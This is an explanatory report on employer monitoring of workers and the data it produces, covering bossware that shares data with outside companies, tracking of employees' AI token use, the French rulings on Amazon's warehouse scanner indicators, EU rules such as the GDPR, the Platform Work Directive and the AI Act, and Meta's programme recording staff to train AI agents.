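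The videos showed him what Hubstaff could do, but his employer may not have switched on all of those features. The threshold is the more serious omission, because he could lose the work over this use of his data, and he heard about it only after it had hurt other people.

Some managers deliberately don't tell workers about monitoring. One told Sum and colleagues that she kept it from her workers because knowing would make them anxious. Another interviewee, who had been both a worker and a manager for the Canadian government, said that managers sometimes gave notice but that this was "maybe not followed all the time". Workers who had to guess about monitoring were anxious anyway. The study can't show how common such secrecy is, because its recruitment advertisement used the word "surveillance" and so probably attracted people who disliked monitoring.

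People can also discover a new use of their data when somebody acts on it. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes the case of Arianna Anaya, who taught college writing. Her students uploaded essays, often about abuse or eating disorders, to the college's teaching software. Anaya discovered that an administrator was reading the essays and her comments on them when a colleague printed out the comments and criticised her casual tone. The college did not renew her contract a few months later, though she doesn't know exactly why. The administrator had read the material in software meant for teaching, and nobody had installed monitoring software.

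Aiha Nguyen, who studies labour at the research institute Data & Society, told Bussewitz that Microsoft Office and Zoom also have features that can track productivity, and that workers find it hard to tell whether these are on.

### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft introduced a feature called Productivity Score in 2020. Its stated purpose was to show organisations how well they were using Microsoft 365, the company's package of office software. But administrators could also see data on named employees, such as how many of the past 28 days each had sent email or posted in a group chat.

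In late November the Austrian researcher Wolfie Christl publicly criticised the product for turning office software into a tool for watching individuals. About a week later, Microsoft removed the names, so the figures on communication, meetings, teamwork, shared documents and mobile working would now cover only the organisation as a whole. It kept device identifiers in three technical measures, such as network connection quality, so that support staff could fix the devices. Microsoft also said it would make clearer in the product that the score measured technology adoption, not individual behaviour.

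Removing the screen that showed names was a stronger limit than a promise by managers not to look. It also took effect for every customer at once, whereas a protest against one employer would have changed only one office. But Microsoft still needed records of individual activity to calculate the totals, and its separate usage reports for administrators could still show names. In 2021 it began hiding those names by default, though administrators can choose to show them again. No law required these changes, so Microsoft could reverse them.

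### Data sent to outside companies

Removing names from a manager's screen does not stop people outside the organisation from seeing the data. In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked whether nine products send data to outsiders: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. This is the investigation by researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley that the Associated Press described in August. The researchers signed up as an employer, set up accounts for workers and logged in as those workers. As they did so, they used HTTP Toolkit, a free program that intercepts internet traffic, to capture what each product sent and where it went.

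All nine products sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and the employer's name, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside internet domains, one of which belonged to the Russian search company Yandex. Each product sent this information to between 14 and 54 domains. Three products could track a worker's precise location while the app was in the background, potentially after the worker had clocked out.

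The press release from Northeastern University overstates the result by referring to "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies". The count was 145 domains, and some companies own several of them. Google, for example, owns both google.com and googletagmanager.com. Some recipients also provide ordinary services, such as Stripe, which processes payments. Of the 121 instances, 76 involved managers' accounts and 45 involved ordinary workers'. The test shows which data left the products, but not what the recipients did with them, and the published findings don't list screenshots or productivity scores among the data sent.

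An email address is enough to connect someone's records across many databases, and data brokers sell this as a service, according to Kaplan and colleagues. Only two of the nine vendors named any recipients of the data in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete. An employer that had read every policy still could not have told its staff where all their data went. A marketing coordinator in Mexico interviewed by Sum and colleagues, who had tracking software on her own computer, had wondered whether it was causing the targeted advertisements she saw. The vendor study can't confirm that, but it makes her suspicion more reasonable.

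Four of the nine vendors replied when the researchers sent them the findings, according to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026). Time Doctor replied through a chatbot that external communications "may serve legitimate tracking, analytics or operational purposes". When I Work asked the researchers to send the findings again, and Hubstaff promised to respond by the end of the day. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, said the company shared only the minimum necessary data with trusted vendors and that the vast majority of it was non-identifiable.

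Hale also told The Verge that the researchers seemed to have confused marketing cookies on Deputy's public website with its secure application for employees. Stephanie Nguyen, who led the study, replied that they had followed a worker's experience from the moment they clicked "Log In", and that names and email addresses went to outside companies whenever anyone used the application. Feiner reports both statements in *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*. Anyone with a trial account could repeat the test, so this disagreement should be fairly easy to settle.

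### Records of AI use

Employers now also hold detailed records of how their staff use AI tools. Vendors usually charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so a company needs usage records to check its bill and find waste. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft employees were using $10,000 to $28,000 worth of tokens a month, while the median was $300. Microsoft treated the heavy use as a cost to control, though other employers have taken high token use as a sign of a good employee.

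Accenture, a consulting firm, began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools in February 2026. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) quotes an internal email saying that use of the tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" that summer. Staff in 12 European countries are exempt. This isn't scope creep, because the firm announced how it would use the data when it began collecting it. The policy may still be unwise, since logging in doesn't show that anyone did useful work, and one person familiar with it called some of the tools "broken slop generators".

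KPMG's records seem to have moved further from their original purpose. *KPMG Introduces Employee AI Tracking to Move From Adoption to Productivity* (McCann, 2026) describes a dashboard that the firm gave its US advisory division in late 2025 to track how often people used AI and what they gained from it. Consultants could compare themselves with their peers and with the firm's targets. SightsIn Plus cites reports that KPMG plans to include the usage data in annual performance assessments. If it does, data that consultants could use to compare themselves with others will also help decide their ratings.

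At Amazon, a leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to move up the ranking, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees suspected managers were watching it anyway. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been an approved tool.

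In October 2026 Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, in which Terkowitz (2026) introduces a memo from engineering leaders to the company's software engineers. The leaders called measures such as token usage "deeply flawed" but said they correlated well with the results that mattered. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the leaders also considered it appropriate for engineers to use the measures, with care, when thinking about their careers. The memo doesn't say whether managers use them in formal reviews, but an engineer who relied on the earlier assurance now has good reason to doubt it.

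The correlation is also weak support for judging individuals. Good engineers may take up new tools sooner, and anyone who knows that token counts matter can use more tokens. The memo more sensibly advises managers to ask why the teams that use AI least are not benefiting, and to check whether the heaviest users are delivering more. It also advises engineers who find that the tools don't help to document the reasons, which the leaders say shows good judgement.

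Meta went further than Amazon by making AI use a formal part of performance reviews. The policy was fully active by February, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). In July, 26 employees sued the company over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that Meta used token-usage dashboards, keystroke data and internal AI systems to choose whom to dismiss, and that this disproportionately affected people on medical, parental or family leave. Meta says the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" (Fox Business, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*).

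The alleged harm is easy to picture. Someone who spent three of the past six months on parental leave would have used about half as many tokens as a colleague who used AI at the same rate while working. That gap would be harmless if a manager used the records only to check Meta's AI bill, but in a ranking for layoffs it would count against the parent unless someone corrected for the leave.

### Whether usage targets work

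Employers have a reasonable argument for putting some pressure on staff to use AI. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's leaderboard was unhealthy. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive as a result. Consulting firms also have to persuade clients that they know how to use AI, and executives at several firms say senior staff are slower to adopt it than junior staff.

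The medical-device company that required 200 queries a month offers better evidence than these opinions. In the first month, when use was voluntary, 14.8 percent of its employees tried the AI assistant. Another 31.2 percent first used it the next month, under the quota. The company warned employees who missed the quota and fined those who repeatedly missed it 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The quota got people to try the tool, but it also made them send unnecessary queries to meet it. Among employees who used the assistant, 95 percent sent no more than 220 queries a month.

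After three months the company halved the target, but its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target reduced each employee's monthly total by 29 queries on average, and about 26 of those were repeated or unrelated to work, so the company apparently lost little useful activity. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7 percent. The branches were not assigned at random, so something else could have raised sales in the early ones, but sales in the early and late branches had followed similar trends beforehand.

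This company also kept far more data than it needed to enforce the quota, which requires only a count of each person's queries. The platform stored the full text and time of every query, but managers at headquarters did not look at the text before lowering the target. Gong and colleagues later used a language model to sort the queries into work-related and personal ones, taking each employee's job into account. They did this for research, but the company could use the same method to find out who had been asking about a divorce or another job. A quota makes such queries more likely because it encourages people to type whatever comes to mind. Deleting the text would have removed this risk, but it would also have made it impossible to measure the padding, which is a strong argument against the quota.

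### Notice laws and a test of proportion

American law mostly requires employers to announce monitoring. New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine all have such rules, as Bussewitz notes. In New York, employers must tell new employees in writing that their telephone, email and internet use may be monitored, but the rule does not limit how employers use the data. An employer could give this notice in January and introduce an 85 percent productivity threshold in June without further notice. Maine also bans visual monitoring in employees' homes and personal vehicles unless their duties require it. This would probably protect someone with an ordinary desk job from a compulsory webcam at home, but a nurse who sees patients by video would still need one.

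California comes closest to purpose limitation. Its consumer privacy law, which has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023, requires businesses to use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection or to another disclosed, compatible purpose. The state legislature also passed Senate Bill 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a rule similar to one in Senator Simon's 1991 bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7 in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad.

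Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* argues that "notice and consent" has failed and that legislators should ban the sale or sharing of worker data, the collection of sensitive data, and unlimited retention. The criticism of consent is persuasive because a worker who refuses the software may lose the job. But a ban on all sharing would need exceptions, since an employer may have to send names to a payroll company. A narrower ban on sharing with advertisers and data brokers would address the worst practices the nine-product study found.

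In May 2025, a parliamentary committee in the Australian state of Victoria recommended that employers should have to show that their surveillance of workers is reasonable, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate objective. Victoria's existing workplace surveillance law mainly bans devices in places such as toilets and changing rooms, while neighbouring New South Wales generally requires employers to give 14 days' notice.

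A court applying such a test would probably accept the medical-device company's objective of getting people to try a new tool. It might also accept counting queries, at least for the first few months. Storing every question under the employee's name would be harder to justify, because the company could enforce its quota without the text. To learn whether people were using the tool well, a company could study a sample of questions with the names removed. Employers could fairly complain that "proportionate" is vague and that they would not know in advance what a court would accept. The test would also have to apply again whenever the use of the data changed, since a count that is proportionate for planning training may not be for choosing whom to lay off.

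## Warehouse scanners and European limits on worker data

European law requires employers to keep monitoring proportionate, but a regulator and a court can apply that test to the same facts and disagree. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly for how it monitored workers in Amazon's large French warehouses. Two years later France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the disputed measurements were lawful. It reduced the fine to €15 million but did not cancel it, mainly because Amazon had kept the data too long.

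### How a parcel scanner times a worker

Each worker in these warehouses carries a handheld barcode scanner. A worker shelving an item scans it and its location so that Amazon can find it when a customer orders it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, the scanner also identifies its user. Each scan therefore also records what a worker was doing at a particular second.

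Amazon can measure a worker's pace just by subtracting each scan time from the next. Suppose someone stores items at 10:00:00, 10:00:01 and 10:00:20, then scans nothing until 10:12:20. The one-second gap suggests a careless scan, while the twelve-minute gap could mean a broken scanner, a problem with the task or a long break. Amazon said it tracked 43 indicators through the scanners, and the authority found three of them unlawful in themselves.

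| Indicator | What triggers it | Amazon's reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | A worker storing items scans one less than 1.25 seconds after the last | Such a short gap probably means an inventory error or a safety risk |
| "Idle time" | The scanner is inactive for ten minutes or more | The worker may have a technical problem, need help or be taking an unauthorised break |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | The scanner is inactive for between one and ten minutes | Supervisors can't check in person whether thousands of workers are at their stations around breaks and shift changes |

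Supervisors could see each worker's latest error, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any idle time, shown as a blue bar. They could also view the past 31 days of data. If a worker had too much idle time, or if weekly performance fell by more than 10 percent, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss whether the worker needed retraining. The authority found that Amazon disciplined workers after such letters.

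Amazon was using the same scans to manage stock, help people in difficulty, plan work and rate its staff. Whether this was scope creep depends on what Amazon told workers at the start. Until April 2020, it did not make sure that temporary workers had its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting their data. In 2019 its French warehouses had about 21,000 temporary workers and 6,200 permanent ones, so many workers may not have known what the data were for.

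### What the authority accepted and rejected

CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) accepts that the heavy demands on Amazon's business and its high performance targets can justify the scanner system. Supervisors may use live data to see when someone needs help or to move people to a busier task. The company may also use weekly statistics on each worker to plan teams, assess performance and decide who needs training. An employer can therefore rate people with data from equipment that tracks parcels, as long as it uses no more detail than the rating requires.

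Amazon's legal basis for the three indicators was legitimate interest. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. This balance depends partly on what those people can reasonably expect. Inside Privacy describes a case in which the EU's Court of Justice considered that French railway customers should not have to expect the railway to process their title or gender identity when they buy a ticket.

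The authority accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in quality and safety, but thought the company's many other indicators were enough to serve that interest. Warehouse workers could expect some supervision, but not monitoring to the nearest second. With the two inactivity signals, a worker might also have to justify even a very short pause in scanning.

Keeping every indicator for 31 days broke the principle of data minimisation. A worker who scans 120 items an hour for seven hours a day produces 18,480 timestamped scans over 22 shifts. A supervisor can judge whether this worker is good at packing from four weekly averages. The full record might also show that the worker stops for five minutes at the same time every afternoon, which could point to a medical condition or a time of prayer.

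In setting the fine, the authority considered that the system put several thousand people under continuous pressure, and that this pressure gave Amazon an advantage over other online retailers. The fine also covered the warehouses' cameras. Amazon had not properly told workers and visitors about them, and several people used the video software through one shared account with a weak password, which made it harder to find out who had looked at the footage.

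Amazon called the findings "factually incorrect", according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Fined in France for Employee Monitoring in Warehouses*. It said that warehouse management systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. According to SecurityWeek, it also said that it measured idle time to investigate supply chain problems quickly, not to control workers' every movement. That is plausibly one use of the data, but a technical fault would not be a reason to send the worker a letter.

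During the proceedings, Amazon offered to switch off the fast-scanning signal, raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to 30, and cut retention from 31 days to seven. These offers suggest that it could run its warehouses with much less data, although it may have been willing to accept some inconvenience because it faced a large fine.

### The appeal

The Conseil d'État ruled on December 23, 2025. According to ACA-Europe's digest of court decisions, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, and did not intrude too far on workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

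PPC Land gives the reasons. The fast-scanning signal applied to only one of the four main tasks. It did not require anyone to work at a particular speed and, if anything, would encourage people to slow down. The idle-time signal appeared only after more than ten minutes without a scan and did not affect legal breaks. The latency signal covered only the periods immediately before and after scheduled breaks.

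The authority's summary had described the latency signal as a way to monitor interruptions constantly, whereas the court treated it as a check on whether people left early or came back late. Measuring a few moments of the day is less intrusive than measuring the whole shift, so this part of the judgment seems reasonable. The court's argument on idle time is weaker. A ten-minute threshold filters out short pauses, but a worker with a good reason for a long one still has to explain it.

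The court agreed with the authority on retention. Amazon had kept all the indicators for 31 days without distinguishing between them, and used them for several purposes. Under the GDPR, a company must prove that it needs the data it holds, and Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for so long. The court called this "serious negligence".

This half of the judgment is probably more useful for limiting scope creep. An employer that must justify each indicator can't keep all the data on the grounds that one purpose requires some of it. Amazon may need yesterday's errors to decide whom to coach today, but that doesn't justify keeping a record of someone's pauses from three weeks ago.

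Enforcement was slow, however. The final ruling came more than six years after inspectors visited the warehouses in November 2019, when many of the temporary workers had presumably left. Penalties for employers are also fairly rare. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* reports that the authority sanctioned 16 organisations in 2025 over video surveillance of employees, a small number for a country of France's size.

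### Testing a new purpose

The authority did not fine Amazon for changing the purpose of its data. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, an organisation that wants to use data for a new purpose must check whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the people concerned consent or a specific law allows the new use. The article lists five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards.

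Suppose a software company runs a help desk with 40 agents. Its telephone system logs the start and end of each call, the agent who took it and the type of problem. The company told the agents that it would use the logs to follow up on customers' problems and to decide how many agents to schedule for each shift. A year later it has to cut eight jobs, and a manager proposes to dismiss the eight agents with the longest average calls.

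The link between planning shifts and choosing whom to dismiss is weak. Both concern the help desk's workload, but a planner only needs to know how many calls arrive each hour and how long they last, while decisions about dismissals depend on who answered them.

The context also counts against the manager, because the agents depend on the company for their income and couldn't refuse the logging. They had heard only about shifts and customers' problems, so they had no reason to expect that they might lose their jobs over a long call.

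The manager's best argument is that call times are not among the kinds of information the GDPR specially protects, such as health, religion and union membership. But if the system also records why agents were unavailable, the log may contain medical appointments.

Agents can lose their jobs because of this ranking, and it could easily be unfair. An agent who deals with failed installations may average twelve minutes, while one who resets passwords averages four. The call reports of the 1980s were unfair in the same way.

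Safeguards can include replacing names with codes. That would work well for planning shifts, but the company has to know who an agent is to dismiss them. It could also compare only calls of the same type and let agents challenge their figures. This would make the ranking fairer, but the agents would still have had no reason to expect it.

The GDPR gives the factors no weights and allows for others, so deciding compatibility takes judgment. In this case a regulator would probably find the new use incompatible. Using the logs to find which software fault causes the most calls would almost certainly be compatible. Using them to offer a course to agents who take unusually long over one kind of problem is a closer case, because it has more to do with serving customers than the new use does and has milder consequences. But agents would have good reason to worry about who else might see the list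 of names.

Even if its plan to dismiss people fails the compatibility test, the company could announce that from next month it will also use call times to assess agents, and then collect new data for that purpose. It would still have to show that this was necessary and proportionate, and comply with employment law. The test therefore mainly protects people from having old data used against them. This is still useful, because agents who know that long calls count against them can at least shorten their calls, possibly to the detriment of customers.

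### Why consent is weak at work

Under the GDPR, the company could avoid the compatibility test by getting the agents' consent, but only if they gave it freely and could refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. An agent asked by the manager who is choosing whom to dismiss will reasonably suspect that refusing is risky. Because of this imbalance of power, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers employees' consent unlikely to be valid in most cases.

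Consent would also make little practical sense here. If 30 agents agree and ten refuse, the company can rank only the 30. If refusing protects the other ten from dismissal, everyone should refuse. If the company instead judges the ten by another method, it could have used that method for everyone.

Employees can consent freely when refusing has no negative consequences for them. The Board gives the example of a film crew that wants to film in an office. Employees who don't want to appear can work at similar desks elsewhere in the building while the crew is there.

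### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law (DWF, *Newsletter Tech / Data*, 2025). The proposal would treat reuse for scientific research or statistics as compatible without applying the five factors. It would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. It was still a proposal in April 2026, when DWF (2026) reported on a joint opinion from the EU's data protection bodies, and the existing tests apply unless the EU adopts it.

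The proposal wouldn't allow the help-desk manager's plan, because choosing whom to dismiss is neither research nor statistics. It might help a company that wanted to train an AI system on the agents' calls, but the company would still have to weigh its interest against the agents' rights.

### A list of forbidden data

For people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, the EU has gone further than a general test. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) forbids certain kinds of data processing whatever the platform's reason. A platform's automated monitoring and decision-making systems may not:

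- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data from private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives;
- collect data while a worker is neither offering nor performing work through the platform;
- use personal data to predict whether a worker will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union;
- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation;
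- identify a worker by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database of many people.

These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees, and they apply from the start of recruitment. A platform may still compare a courier's face with that courier's own stored photograph, which helps stop people from renting out their accounts. The directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

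A ban on processing data leaves less to argue about than a limit on the purposes it can be used for. For example, a delivery platform might want software to scan couriers' private messages for complaints about rude customers. Under the compatibility test, it could point to the benefits for couriers and promise to remove their names, but Article 7 bans the scanning whatever its purpose. If the platform never processes the messages, it also can't use them later to find out who is organising a strike. The closed-loop rule for drowsiness warnings in cars has the same advantage.

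But Article 7 also restricts some uses of data. A platform needs couriers' locations to assign deliveries. If fifteen couriers gather outside a union's office while logged in, the platform can lawfully know where they are, but it may not infer from their locations who belongs to the union. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the platform had made that inference. Researchers can more easily check whether an app sends location data after a courier logs off by capturing its traffic, as Kaplan and colleagues did with office monitoring products.

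A list of forbidden data also covers only what legislators thought of. Article 7 doesn't list idle time, so it would not have stopped Amazon's indicators even if the warehouse staff had been platform workers. Bans work best for data that employers rarely need and can easily abuse, such as private conversations. When a job requires the data, as with a courier's location or a warehouse worker's scans, the law has to limit how employers use the data and how long they keep it.

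### The deadline of December 2026

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done this, and reported that about half of the other countries were still debating legislation. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026).

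Germany was among the late countries. Its upper house called on the government to present a draft bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly instead of using subcontractors. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support that idea in *Employees without Employers*. According to Stawiska, unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their labour laws.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a courier generally can't rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a private platform. Late countries risk fines, but the fines don't compensate the courier. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Those outside the four countries that have acted must rely mostly on the GDPR and any protection already in their national law until their own governments act.

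### Inferring emotions at work

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in any workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act allows most other AI systems that evaluate workers, but sets conditions such as keeping logs.

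In non-binding guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. On this reading, the ban prevents an employer from using software to judge a call-centre agent's mood from the sound of the agent's voice, but not from the wording of the agent's emails. Burger King's chatbot, which tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, would probably also fall outside the ban if it only checks their words. Couriers have more protection here, because Article 7 covers data on their emotional state whatever the source.

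The Act treats tiredness and pain as physical states, not emotions, so a trucking company can use a camera to detect a drowsy driver. The guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health. An employer can't use it to look for angry employees who might steal, or to monitor everyone's stress to prevent burnout.

The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition purely for an agent's own training, provided that the results don't go to the human resources department or affect the agent's assessment or promotion. Whether the system is legal therefore depends on who sees the results and how they use them. The call centre would break the law if it later showed the scores to a manager deciding on promotions, even if the software hadn't changed.

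The Commission's 2025 proposals for the AI Act would mainly delay the duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes most software for evaluating workers. The proposals would leave the ban on inferring emotions in place.

### Extending the rules to all workers

In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management that would cover all workers. Its recommendations borrow from Article 7, including its bans on processing data about emotional states, private conversations and behaviour outside work. They would also require a human to decide matters such as hiring, dismissal and pay.

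The Parliament can't propose legislation, so the next step depends on the European Commission. The Commission planned a "Quality Jobs Act" for the end of 2026 and consulted unions and employers on whether the act should cover algorithmic management. However, the Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* lists "algorithmic management guidance" among its policies. Guidance might help well-meaning employers, but it would give workers no new rights to enforce.

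Employers' organisations such as BusinessEurope argue that existing law is enough. The GDPR, the AI Act, health and safety law and national rules on consulting staff already overlap, and a small firm may need a lawyer to find out which of them apply to its scheduling software. The Amazon case partly supports this, since even the authority and the court disagreed about whether three simple measurements were lawful. But this uncertainty comes from balancing tests, and a rule against scanning private messages would be much easier for a small firm to follow.

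A stronger objection is that rules written for couriers don't suit every job. A company's security team needs to know at midnight that someone has just logged in from another country with an employee's password. Banks are legally required to record some of their traders' phone calls, and the recordings will inevitably include private remarks. A law covering all workers would need exceptions for cases like these. Each exception would let an employer collect data that somebody may later want for another reason, so each would need its own limits on what the data can be used for and how long it can be kept.

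## Meta's recording of employees to train AI

Employers usually monitor staff to manage or protect them, but in April 2026 Meta began recording its American employees to train AI agents to do office work. It told them the purpose and promised not to use the recordings for anything else. Two months later it suspended the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, after an engineer reported that anyone in the company could read data the programme had collected.

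### Why Meta wanted the recordings

On April 21, a researcher in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, posted a memo about the new software. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related applications and websites, and occasionally take a screenshot for context. Paul and Horwitz, who saw the memo for Reuters, report that Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks they still did poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

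Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content. He said models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

An agent that operates a computer receives an instruction and a picture of the screen, then chooses the next action. Developers can train it by pairing each recorded screen with what the person did next, then adjusting the model until it tends to choose the same action. For example, a recording might show an employee opening an expense form, clicking a menu marked "Currency" and selecting euros. A written guide to filing expenses might mention the currency, but it wouldn't show where the menu was or what the employee did if it failed to open.

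This makes it hard to leave out what was on the screen. A model can learn nothing from a click 400 pixels from the left and 220 from the top unless the data also shows what was there. Another spokesperson, Dave Arnold, later said the programme focused on how people interact with computers and not on the content of their screens. That may accurately describe Meta's intentions, but the software still had to record some of the content.

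Meta could have paid people to produce recordings. It owned 49 percent of Scale AI, which had built its business on collecting this kind of data from contractors, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. In a leaked recording of a company meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his reason for using employees instead. He said that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

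That is a poor reason for recording how people use dropdown menus, but it makes more sense if Meta also wanted its models to learn how employees decide what to do. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had described this larger ambition in an April memo about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. So Meta didn't hide the ambition, but the talk of menus and shortcuts made the programme sound more modest than it was.

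### Employees' objections

When employees asked Bosworth whether they could opt out, he said not on a company laptop. The software could observe them in Gmail, so he suggested that anyone with concerns might want to avoid checking personal email at work. When someone asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, he answered, "the usual kind?"

Employees who avoided personal email could still have had private information recorded. They worried that the software could capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Software that records keystrokes also records passwords unless it recognises the login box and stops recording. Some employees had visas that Meta sponsored and may well have needed a work computer for the paperwork.

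Others feared that they were training their replacements. Two days after the memo, Meta confirmed that it would lay off a tenth of its workforce. It had also considered shrinking many teams by 60 percent, on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams do equally well, according to a Reuters report described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Meta made the first cuts on May 20 but called off planning for another round in November. These events made the fear reasonable, though they don't prove that Meta meant to replace particular people with agents trained on their recordings. Taylor's observers had also recorded workers' skills for management's benefit, but they used the results to set tasks for other workers.

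*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that a petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by June 3. By September it had more than 1,800. The signatories warned Meta that collecting the data created a risk of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure".

### A wider collection than employees expected

When the programme began, Meta did not publicly name the applications it covered. On May 29, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that it covered more than 200 applications and websites. Some employees working from home had used up a month's internet allowance within days. Mouse movements alone could hardly explain this. If the software stored 20 bytes for each position and recorded 60 positions a second, an eight-hour day would produce about 35 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of high-definition video. The software was either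 sending much more than mouse movements or sending them very inefficiently.

One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the software's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached the programme to its existing data security software, which gave it access to code changes, the web addresses people visited, the times their computers slept and woke, and anything they copied and pasted. She also found that the programme stored this material without encryption. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same results. Her post about the findings later disappeared. Arnold called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not answer questions about specific claims or say whether Meta had removed the post.

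On June 2, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told staff that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions. He also said that Meta remained confident in its original privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review" (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*).

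The pause was useful for a planned task such as booking a medical appointment, but less useful when something private arrived unexpectedly, because the employee had to stop the recording before opening it. It also affected only the employee's own computer. If two colleagues were discussing an illness by chat and one paused the software, it would presumably still record the conversation on the other's screen.

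### The exposure in June

Kasriel later said that Meta discovered the exposure on June 18 and addressed it within four hours, but eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reports that this first fix did not last. On Monday, June 22, an engineer said in an internal security notice that databases of the programme's recordings had been open to everyone in the company. The notice referred to employee data in 45,000 tables. Meta classed the incident as severity 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5, according to *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026).

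The exposed data included prompts that employees had typed into AI tools, transcriptions, private conversations and "people & performance data", according to internal documents that Paul and Singh saw for Reuters. The performance data could have come from a manager writing a review on a recorded computer, so it doesn't show that Meta was using the programme to rate people. The tables also included sensitivity ratings from 1 to 4, so Meta had apparently labelled at least some of the data by sensitivity, but other employees could still access it.

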